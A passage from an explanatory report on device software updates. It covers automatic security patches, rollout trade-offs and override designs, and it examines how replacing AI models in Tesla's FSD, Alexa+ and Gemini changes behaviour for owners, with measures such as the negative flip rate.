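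Jacob Baines, a VulnCheck researcher, later checked which versions were running on firewalls visible from the internet. Avanet's *More than 4,000 Sophos firewalls are still affected by the vulnerability* quotes his results. More than 99% had not moved to a version containing the full patch, but about 93% ran a version that could receive the hotfix. The remaining 6% or so, over 4,000 firewalls, were too old to receive it.

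The default setting therefore probably protected far more firewalls than upgrades did. The comparison exaggerates customers' neglect, because customers who had the hotfix had less reason to upgrade. Baines also inferred from the version numbers that firewalls had installed the hotfix, without checking each firewall.

When attackers targeted firewalls running unsupported software, Sophos wrote a hotfix for some of those versions too. It reported that 99% of the affected organisations had automatic hotfixes turned on, although they could have turned the setting off. Letting customers opt out need not leave many devices exposed, at least when the automatic repair is narrow and customers have no grievance against it.

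### What owners risk by accepting every update

*A Mapping Analysis of Requirements Between the CRA and the GDPR* (2025) notes that updates often break things that used to work, even in critical software such as the Linux kernel, the core of many operating systems. In July 2024, CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' computers all at once and crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines. It withdrew the update in less than 80 minutes, but people had to repair many of the computers by hand. Faulty updates from Volvo and Jeep also put drivers in danger.

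In Fraunhofer ISI's *Smart speakers, wearables and sensors*, the researcher Frank Ebbers asks who is liable if a faulty automatic update to a portable heart monitor leads to a death. Under the EU's new liability law, the manufacturer usually will be. That gives manufacturers a reason to test updates carefully, but it does little for a patient who could not postpone the update.

An update can also work as the manufacturer intended and still harm the owner. Apple's January 2017 update combined security fixes with a slowdown. HP defends rejecting other companies' cartridges partly on security grounds. If owners must accept everything a manufacturer calls a security update, the manufacturer can use such updates to impose restrictions.

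Bad experiences then make some people avoid later updates. *Hey Google, What Exactly Do Your Security Patches Tell Us?* (2019) cites research by Mathur and Chetty, which found that Android users who had had trouble with updates were more likely to avoid automatic app updates. This is only a correlation, and cautious people may be more likely both to avoid updates and to remember failures. The Tesla owners who kept their cars off Wi-Fi in 2019 are a clearer example because they were reacting to a particular update. While offline, they would also have missed any security fixes.

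An unwanted change can lead owners to turn off automatic updates, and the manufacturer should take this into account before making one. Suppose a million people receive a security fix bundled with a redesign they dislike, and 2% respond by turning off automatic updates. The manufacturer has patched this flaw on every device, but 20,000 devices will miss the next fix.

Automatic updates also give people less practice in making decisions about updates. *Transferring Update Behavior from Smartphones to Smart Consumer Devices* (2021) warns that people who rarely deal with updates on their phones may find these decisions harder on devices that don't update themselves.

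### A worked example: everyone at once or in stages

A manufacturer with a security fix can send it to every device immediately or try it on a small group first. The following illustration uses invented figures to compare the two. It needs five quantities:

- *q*, the probability that the update causes a fault on a device;
- *F*, the loss when it does;
- *d*, the number of days that most devices wait in a staged rollout;
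- *h*, the probability per day that an attacker succeeds against an unpatched device;
- *A*, the loss from a successful attack.

If every device gets the update at once, faults cost an average of *qF* per device. In a staged rollout, the manufacturer finds the fault in the first group and corrects it before the other devices install anything. Those devices avoid the fault but stay open to attack for *d* days, which costs an average of about *dhA* each. Sending the update to everyone at once is better when

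*dhA* > *qF*, or *h* > *qF*/(*dA*).

Suppose *q* = 1%, *F* = $500, *d* = 7 and *A* = $10,000. The average loss from faults is $5 per device, and the threshold is

$5 ÷ (7 × $10,000) ≈ 0.007% a day.

That is one device in 14,000 each day, or about one in 2,000 over the week. If attackers are more successful than that, the manufacturer should not wait.

The calculation assumes that the manufacturer finds the fault within *d* days. If it finds only half of the faults within a week, waiting a week avoids only half of the loss, and the threshold falls to about 0.0036%. Some faults, such as the one in Volvo's brake software, take longer than a week to discover.

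The formula also assumes that the patch stops every attack. If it stops only half of them, installing it early is worth half as much, and the threshold doubles to about 0.014%. The formula ignores losses in the first group, which are small if the group is small.

For most flaws, *h* is probably far below the threshold for sending the update to everyone at once. Suppose attackers have a 1.4% chance of ever using a flaw and, if they do, they break into 1% of unpatched devices over 80 days. Then *h* is about 0.00018% a day, or one-fortieth of the threshold. But if attackers are already breaking into 1% of unpatched devices every week, *h* is about 0.14% a day, or 20 times the threshold. The manufacturer's knowledge of current attacks therefore matters much more than whether it calls something a security update.

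The threshold also depends on whose losses are counted. If a hijacked router costs its owner only $100 in lost time and slow internet, the threshold for that owner is about 0.7% a day, 100 times higher than before. The other $9,900 of damage falls on people the attackers reach through the router. An owner who considers only their own losses could therefore sensibly wait when everyone else needs them to update. This is the best reason not to let owners decide on every security update, but it doesn't apply to flaws that endanger only the owner.

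### Five ways to combine speed and control

Manufacturers and regulators can choose between several designs, or combine them. The table compares how each would cope with four problems.

| Design | Attack within days | Fault that appears quickly | Fault that appears after weeks | Unwanted restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate security updates | Protects well if installation is automatic | Little help | Little help | Owner can decline it |
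| Short deferral | Leaves a gap | Helps if others install first | No help | Only postpones it |
| Staged rollout | Leaves a gap for later groups | Protects later groups | Little help | No help |
| Disconnecting unpatched devices | Protects other people | Owner can wait offline | Owner can wait offline | Owner can refuse but loses online functions |
| Emergency override | Protects well | No help | No help | Depends on the later review |

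Apple showed in September 2026 that a large manufacturer can separate security fixes from new functions, at least for a while. It released iOS 27, a major new version, on the same day as iOS 26.7, which contained only security fixes. MacRumors' *Apple Releases iOS 26.7 With Security Fixes* (2026) reported that iPhones offered iOS 26.7 by default and listed iOS 27 as an option below it. Chawake's *iOS 26.7 arrives as Apple’s security-only alternative to iOS 27* (2026) reported that the smaller update fixed dozens of flaws. Apple had announced in June that it would release security fixes ahead of its major versions because of AI-driven threats, according to MacDailyNews' *Apple accelerates security updates to counter AI-powered cyber threats* (2026).

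Owners could therefore refuse the new version without giving up security. However, MacRumors expected Apple to start offering iOS 27 as the main update within weeks, and owners have this choice only as long as Apple keeps fixing the older version. Separating security fixes from other changes is also harder for a small manufacturer, which has to test each fix on several versions. *Empowering IoT Firmware Secure Update with Customization Rights* (2025) proposes dividing firmware into modules so that a manufacturer can replace one part and keep the owner's changes to the rest. The paper reports tests on devices with processors as slow as 400 MHz, so cheap hardware alone may not justify bundling security fixes with other changes.

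Separating security fixes from feature updates doesn't help when the fix itself is faulty, as happened to CrowdStrike's customers. It also can't preserve a function if the only safe repair is to remove it.

Deferring an update for a day or two lets someone finish a journey or a work call before a restart. It also gives obvious faults time to appear, if other people install the update first. In the BeyondTrust case, a three-day limit would have expired before Google observed the first attacks, while a seven-day limit would have left devices open to all six groups. No fixed limit suits every flaw, so the manufacturer should shorten the deferral when attacks begin and tell owners why.

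Professionals often have more freedom than private owners to delay a patch. *To Patch, or not To Patch?* (2023) examined how system administrators help one another online to decide about patches. Dissanayake and Zahedi (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Automation in Software Security Patch Management*, interviewed 17 healthcare practitioners about the limits of automation and the role people still play. Private owners rarely have colleagues to ask or a spare device for testing, but they can benefit from other people's reports if the manufacturer publishes known faults during the deferral period.

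**Staged rollout.** The manufacturer sends the update to perhaps 1% of devices, watches for crashes and complaints, and then expands the group. The first group must be large enough. If a fault affects one device in 1,000, the chance that at least one device in a group of *n* has it is

1 − 0.999ⁿ.

That is about 63% for 1,000 devices and more than 99% for 5,000. The manufacturer still has to notice the fault, and a single complaint may not be enough for that. The group should also include old devices, worn batteries and unusual settings, since a trial on new phones would have revealed little about the iPhone slowdown.

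Staging a security fix gives an attacker who gets a copy from the first group time to study it while everyone else waits. Staging also doesn't stop a restriction that the manufacturer wants, because the update appears to be working as planned. HP's cartridge check, which had a delayed start, would probably have passed any trial. Some owners also have to go first. Manufacturers could ask for volunteers, but volunteers tend to be enthusiasts whose devices may not resemble everyone else's.

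A manufacturer or network operator can let owners keep old software but block dangerous connections until they update. This protects other people without changing the device. The block suits a camera that can still record to a memory card, but it would make an Echo speaker almost useless. It can also penalize owners for refusing an update, as Sony's did to PlayStation 3 owners who kept Linux. A fair version would block only the connections that create the risk and leave local functions alone.

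Disconnection is hardest on owners who want to update but can't because the manufacturer has ended support. Cutting off their routers may be necessary, but it penalizes them for the manufacturer's decision. Network operators may also have trouble telling which device behind a home router is vulnerable, and could disconnect the whole household as a result.

Under an **emergency override**, the manufacturer could install a fix despite an owner's opt-out, but only under strict conditions and with a review afterwards. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA (2026), already uses a test that could set those conditions. Its June 2026 directive requires federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and lets them defer less serious ones. As Cornelißen explains, the deadline depends on whether attackers can reach the system from the internet, whether they are already using the flaw, whether they can automate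 the attack, and how much control it gives them. In the worst case, an agency has three days to install the fix and must also check whether someone has already broken in.

CISA's directive applies to government agencies and gives manufacturers no power over private devices. But a consumer version could let manufacturers override owners only when all four answers point to serious danger. The manufacturer would have to limit the update to the repair, tell owners immediately what it had changed, and send the evidence to a regulator. The protective exception in Amazon's Kindle settlement was looser because it did not require anyone outside the company to check Amazon's judgement.

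A later review can't prevent the first loss, and a regulator may not have the staff to examine many cases. The override could also become a security weakness, because an attacker who stole the manufacturer's signing key could use it to force updates on owners who had switched them off. Devices would therefore need a second approval from outside the company, which could delay an emergency repair by some hours. The regulator would also need the power to order a remedy. A manufacturer that removed more than the repair required should have to restore the function in a new version or compensate the owners.

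## Updates that replace an AI model: driver assistance, voice assistants and robots

A manufacturer can warn owners about a lost function, or restore it later, only if it knows what its update changed. When engineers edit a rule, the manufacturer usually knows this. The function that let Teslas roll through stop signs had a top speed and a short list of conditions, so Tesla could tell owners exactly what the recall removed. But much of what newer cars, voice assistants and robots do comes from a learned model, a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers that a computer adjusts while training on examples. Engineers don't write a rule for each situation, so when they replace the model, they can't list every situation in which the device will now act differently.

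### Why a new model is hard to describe

Companies have good reason to retrain a model, because it gets worse when conditions no longer match its training data, for example after a city changes its road markings. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, accepts this but notes that even a small change in training can alter a model's behaviour widely. Adding data sometimes lowers overall accuracy, and training on the same examples in a different order can produce a substantially different result.

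Hatherley calls the resulting problem "update opacity". Even experts can't explain why the current version responds to an input differently from the previous one. In one example, a doctor enters the same symptoms for two similar patients, before and after an update, and gets two different diagnoses. The doctor can't assume the newer one is right, and can't ask the model why it changed, as they could ask a colleague who had changed their mind. The usual tools for explaining AI decisions don't help much, because they analyse only the current version.

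Copies of a model can also come to behave differently if each one retrains on local data. Hatherley is writing about hospitals, but the same could happen with home robots. If each robot learned to tidy from the rooms it worked in, two robots of the same make might handle a glass vase differently after the same update, and one release note couldn't describe both. Owners may also have arranged the house around the robot's old behaviour, such as by keeping breakable things on a shelf it never used to touch.

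### Counting the cases that get worse

Developers can measure part of the change by giving both versions the same test. A negative flip is a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines the negative flip rate as the share of all test cases that flip this way:

negative flip rate = (cases the old model got right and the new one gets wrong) ÷ (all cases).

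Suppose a manufacturer tests two versions of a driving model on 1,000 recorded situations. The old version handles 900 correctly and the new one 930.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 860 | 40 | 900 |
| Old version wrong | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Total | 930 | 70 | 1,000 |

The update corrected 70 of the old model's errors and introduced 40 new ones, so accuracy rose by three percentage points while 4% of cases got worse. A release note that gave only the rise from 90% to 93% would be true but would omit the 40 new errors. The same note would be true of an update that corrected 30 errors and introduced none, or of one that corrected all 100 old errors and introduced 70. The same rise in accuracy is therefore compatible with a negative flip rate anywhere from 0% to 7%.

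*Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) divides the negative flip rate by the new model's error rate. Here that gives 4% ÷ 7%, or about 57%, so more than half of the new version's mistakes are ones the old version didn't make.

These figures depend on the test. If most of the 40 lost cases are left turns at dusk, someone who turns left at dusk every evening has a much worse car than the average suggests. An ordinary test can also miss the problem described in *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024), where an updated model still answers correctly in normal use but becomes easier to fool with a manipulated input.

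Developers also have to agree on the right answer before they can count flips. That is fairly easy when the task is recognising a stop sign and much harder when it is choosing a speed.

### When a more accurate model makes a worse team

People who use a model for a while learn when to trust it. An update can make the model more accurate overall but wrong in new places, and *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) studied how this affects a person who reviews its suggestions. In tests on data from three high-stakes fields, the standard training methods of the time did not produce updates that fitted users' earlier experience. Hatherley reports that in experiments by the same group that year, the joint performance of people and AI dropped sharply after an update, then recovered as people learned how the new version behaved.

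An example with invented figures shows how this can happen. Suppose the old model makes 100 mistakes, and a driver who has learned its weak spots catches 90 of them, leaving 10 uncorrected. The updated model makes 70 mistakes, of which 30 are familiar and 40 are new. The driver still catches 90% of the familiar ones, missing 3, but isn't expecting the new ones and catches only half, missing 20. Uncorrected mistakes rise from 10 to 23, even though the updated model is more accurate. To do no worse than before, the driver would have to catch 33 of the 40 new mistakes, or 82.5%, without having seen them before.

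As a remedy, Bansal and colleagues proposed penalising new errors more heavily during retraining. Developers can adjust the penalty, but a model that must stay correct on cases it already handled may gain less accuracy on others. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) describes an attempt to improve this trade-off by tailoring the update to each user. The best version for each user improved the trade-off by 12.7% on average, but the gain was 60.5% for one user and 3.9% for another.

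Later researchers looked for other ways to reduce negative flips. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) found that the obvious method, retraining on the old and new data together, causes many of them, and proposed blending the old model's weights with the new one's. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) lists several more methods: developers can train the new model partly to imitate the old one, cap the negative flip rate, or keep the old model running and choose between the two models' answers case by case. The paper itself studies a model that learns to decline questions it can't answer. It counts a correct answer as lost if the model now declines to give it, which is a sensible rule for voice assistants too.

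A manufacturer can therefore measure the damage and decide how much to accept. Owners might choose differently, especially those who depend on the 40 cases that got worse.

### What drivers understand after an update

There is little direct evidence on how well drivers understand their car's assistance after an update changes it. The closest recent work concerns silent failures, in which the automation stops coping without warning the driver. *From Awareness to Intent* (2026) studied displays that might help drivers in these failures. Its 48 participants had all driven at least 5,000 km in the past year and either owned a car with driver assistance or knew the technology. Their average age was 27.5, and none was over 42. A negative flip on the road could look just like a silent failure, but the study didn't involve an update.

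Hatherley expects the difficulty to be greatest for people who know the old version well and trust it. Researchers could test this directly by asking long-time users to predict what the car will do in particular situations, once before the update and again a day and a month after it. They could give half of the drivers a list of known regressions to see whether it shortens the dangerous period.

### How Tesla removed drivers' speed setting

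Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, brakes and changes lanes while the driver watches and remains responsible. Drivers could set how far above the speed limit it would go until version 14, released in October 2025, replaced that setting with five profiles called Sloth, Chill, Standard, Hurry and Mad Max. Each profile determines the car's speed and how assertively it changes lanes.

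Magid reports in *Tesla’s FSD no longer lets drivers set their own speed* that only the Sloth setting kept to the speed limit in a test of an early release. In Standard, the car passed a school at 30 mph while its screen showed a limit of 20 mph. No children were present. Electrek's *Tesla ‘Full Self-Driving’ got me a speeding ticket* (2026) describes a fine in Quebec after a car in Standard reached 78 km/h in a 50 km/h zone. The driver used to set the maximum at 15 km/h above the limit, which would have held the car to 65 km/h.

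Tesla deliberately removed the maximum speed setting. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads its AI work, called the control "an anti pattern", meaning a design that looks helpful but works badly. EVANNEX's *Tesla Just Confirmed Max Speed Control Is Not Coming Back to FSD* quotes his post. Tesla wants the car to work out each driver's preferences from their behaviour. A fixed maximum can be wrong when traffic is moving faster or slower. But the driver pays any speeding fine, and a driver who sets a maximum near the limit has already stated a preference, so Tesla doesn't need to infer it.

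This dispute also shows a limit to the usefulness of the negative flip rate. If Tesla defines the right speed as whatever speed its model selects, 78 km/h in that zone may not count as an error.

Drivers may also have to relearn how a profile such as Standard behaves after an update. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *特斯拉确认不会恢复FSD用户自定义最高速度功能，引发车主不满* (2026) that the profiles can change considerably from one update to the next. Some owners found Standard too fast, while others found that even Mad Max sometimes drove below the limit. A reviewer at Teslarati, a site that covers Tesla, wrote that with new versions "some things get better, but others get worse", and preferred how Hurry had behaved in earlier ones.

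Tesla did disclose the loss of the speed setting. Tessie's *2026.38.5.10 release notes & statistics* reproduces Tesla's notes for an October 2026 update that brought the profiles to cars with older computers. Tesla explained that the scroll wheel now changes the profile and no longer sets a precise speed, but it gave no maximum for any profile. Its September notes, reproduced in Tessie's *Version 2026.27.6* (2026), are vaguer. Tesla wrote that it had upgraded a stage of the model's training, "resulting in improvements in a wide variety of driving scenarios". It also made the system that monitors the driver's attention more sensitive. Version 14.3.13 followed in October with the same notes as the version before, according to a post quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Tesla FSD V14.3.13 rolls out with unchanged release notes* (2026).

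The September update also affected people who were driving themselves. A new feature, Automatic Collision Evasion, can switch FSD on if the car detects that a driver isn't paying enough attention, or may have turned FSD off by accident. Electrek noted that FSD had previously run only when the driver started it. The feature may well prevent crashes, though Notebookcheck reported that it works only on divided highways, below 85 mph and with no pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Tesla left those limits out of the release note and referred owners to the manual.

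Owners have few ways to avoid a model they dislike. In the Model S manual page *Software Updates*, Tesla warns that the update screen stays until the owner installs the update, that refusing can make some features inaccessible, and that the warranty doesn't cover harm caused by a missed update. Tesla directs owners to the release notes once installation is complete, and states, "Reverting to a previous software version is not possible." Owners can choose to receive fewer releases and get them after other people have tried them, but they can't choose the driving model separately from the security fixes in the same software.

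They can also leave FSD off. Subscribers lose little by doing so because they can stop paying for the subscription, which was $99 a month when Magid wrote. Someone who bought FSD outright for $8,000 loses more.

### Alexa+ and Gemini

Amazon and Google are replacing their voice assistants with ones that rely on generative AI. Owners still have a working smart speaker, unlike families whose robots lost their servers, but the speaker may respond differently to the same words.

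Hively (2026) explained in *Amazon Prime comes with an Alexa upgrade you should know about* that Alexa+, Amazon's replacement for the older Alexa, is free to Prime members. The columnist in mobiFlip's *Ich habe Alexa+ getestet und nach einer Woche entnervt wieder abgeschaltet* (2026) turned it off after a week. He had long used the older Alexa to switch lights, set timers and play the radio, and complained that Amazon had spoiled the part that worked. One person's experience can't show how often Alexa+ fails at simple tasks, but it does show that at least some owners could switch back to the older Alexa in November 2026.

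An owner who goes back to the old assistant may still find that the speaker does less than it used to. In October 2026, Amazon e-mailed owners of several older Echo models that Alexa could no longer control the speaker's AUX input by voice. The socket still worked, and owners could manage it in the app, according to Keverenge (2026), in *Amazon is taking away this Alexa feature from Echo speakers*. Keverenge didn't link the loss to Alexa+.

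Sharma (2026), in *Google finally reveals exactly when your Android phone will lose Google Assistant*, reports that Google e-mailed Android users in August 2026 to say it would start removing Google Assistant from phones on 4 September, and that they could not switch back to it from Gemini once the process was over. Users had about a month's notice of the exact date, though Google had announced the general plan earlier. By the end of September, the option to switch back had disappeared from several phones that Simons (2026) checked for *Google has started killing Assistant on phones in favor of Gemini*.

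Owners of Google's speakers and smart displays have longer to prepare. Google began offering Gemini on these devices as an optional change in autumn 2025. In November 2026, it announced that Assistant would end on them on 2 August 2027, giving owners more than eight months' notice. Google promised that Gemini would be available on all of them, but Schenck (2026), in *Google Assistant will stop working on smart speakers and displays*, expected some trouble with older hardware. In *I replaced Google Assistant with Gemini across my smart home*, Grush (2026) gives owners two choices before the deadline, switching to Gemini or buying newer devices, neither of which keeps Assistant.

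A long transition is valuable because households can test both assistants on their usual alarms, lights and routines, and report Gemini's failures while Google still has months to fix them. Google would help more by publishing a list of commands that Assistant handles and Gemini doesn't.

### What a useful notice would contain

Hatherley considers "update cards", short documents that tell users how a model's performance, limits and biases have changed. Such a card would need to include information that Tesla's notes leave out.

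| What Tesla wrote | What a driver needs to know |
|---|---|
| "The more assertive the profile, the higher the max speed" | How far above the limit each profile may go, by type of road |
| "Mitigated unnecessary lane biasing and minor tailgating behaviors" | Following distances before and after, and where the car still gets too close |
| "Improved driver monitoring system sensitivity" | Which behaviour now triggers a warning that it didn't trigger before |

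The card should list the situations the manufacturer tested, with results for both versions. It should also describe any pattern in the negative flips (cases the old version handled correctly and the new one does not), because a list of 40 separate failures would not help a driver. If 25 of the 40 involved left turns at dusk, the manufacturer could state that on the card and advise drivers to take over for those turns. The card should also include any change in where, when or at what speed the owner may use the system.

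The number of trials also matters, just as the size of the first group matters in a staged rollout. A test of 300 encounters has about a 5% chance of missing a fault that affects 1% of such encounters, so "No known regressions" is a much weaker assurance after 300 trials than after 30,000.

Hatherley doubts that update cards would solve the problem. They describe the model in general but don't explain why it treats a particular case differently, and people already have too much to read. Frequent updates also make the cards harder to maintain. Tesla, for example, released FSD version 14.3.9 on 9 September 2026 and had reached 14.3.13 by 24 October. These objections count more against long cards than short ones. A car could also show the warning when it matters, such as the first time the driver approaches a junction of the affected kind.

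Manufacturers may object that publishing regressions would invite lawsuits. The EU bans concealing an update's harmful effects, so a company that carefully compares versions may have more to disclose than one that doesn't. Regulators could remove the advantage of not comparing versions by requiring the comparison for any model that controls a vehicle or a robot strong enough to hurt someone.

### Whether the old model could remain available

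A device can store an old model without running it, much as an Android phone keeps its previous system in a second slot. Keeping the old model working with the rest of the device is harder. In September 2026, Tesla rewrote the software that runs its driving model and merged the models for FSD, its robotaxis and the feature that brings a parked car to its owner. Someone who wanted the old driving behavior might therefore need older versions of the other functions too. Tesla would have to repackage the old model, test it with each later security fix and sign the result.

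Running both models at once, so that the car could use the better answer, would need far more computing power. Tesla's older cars probably have little to spare. Tesla trained a "Lite" version for those cars by having it imitate the model on its newer computers.

A company can more easily offer two versions of a model that runs on a server, as Google is doing on home devices over a period of nearly two years. But the cost per person rises as people leave the old version. If an old assistant costs $2 million a year to maintain, that is $2 per user with a million users and $200 with 10,000. An old model also gets less reliable as new devices, roads and services appear. Letting people keep the old version for about a year, with the end date announced at the start, seems more reasonable than a permanent right to it.

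Many owners don't need the whole old model. Electrek pointed out that Teslas still have a speed warning, which Tesla could let drivers turn into a hard limit. This limit would be an ordinary rule outside the learned model, so Tesla could describe it in one sentence and keep it when the model changes. Drivers could press the accelerator to exceed it briefly. Speaker makers could similarly use the old command system for timers and light switches and the new assistant for everything else.
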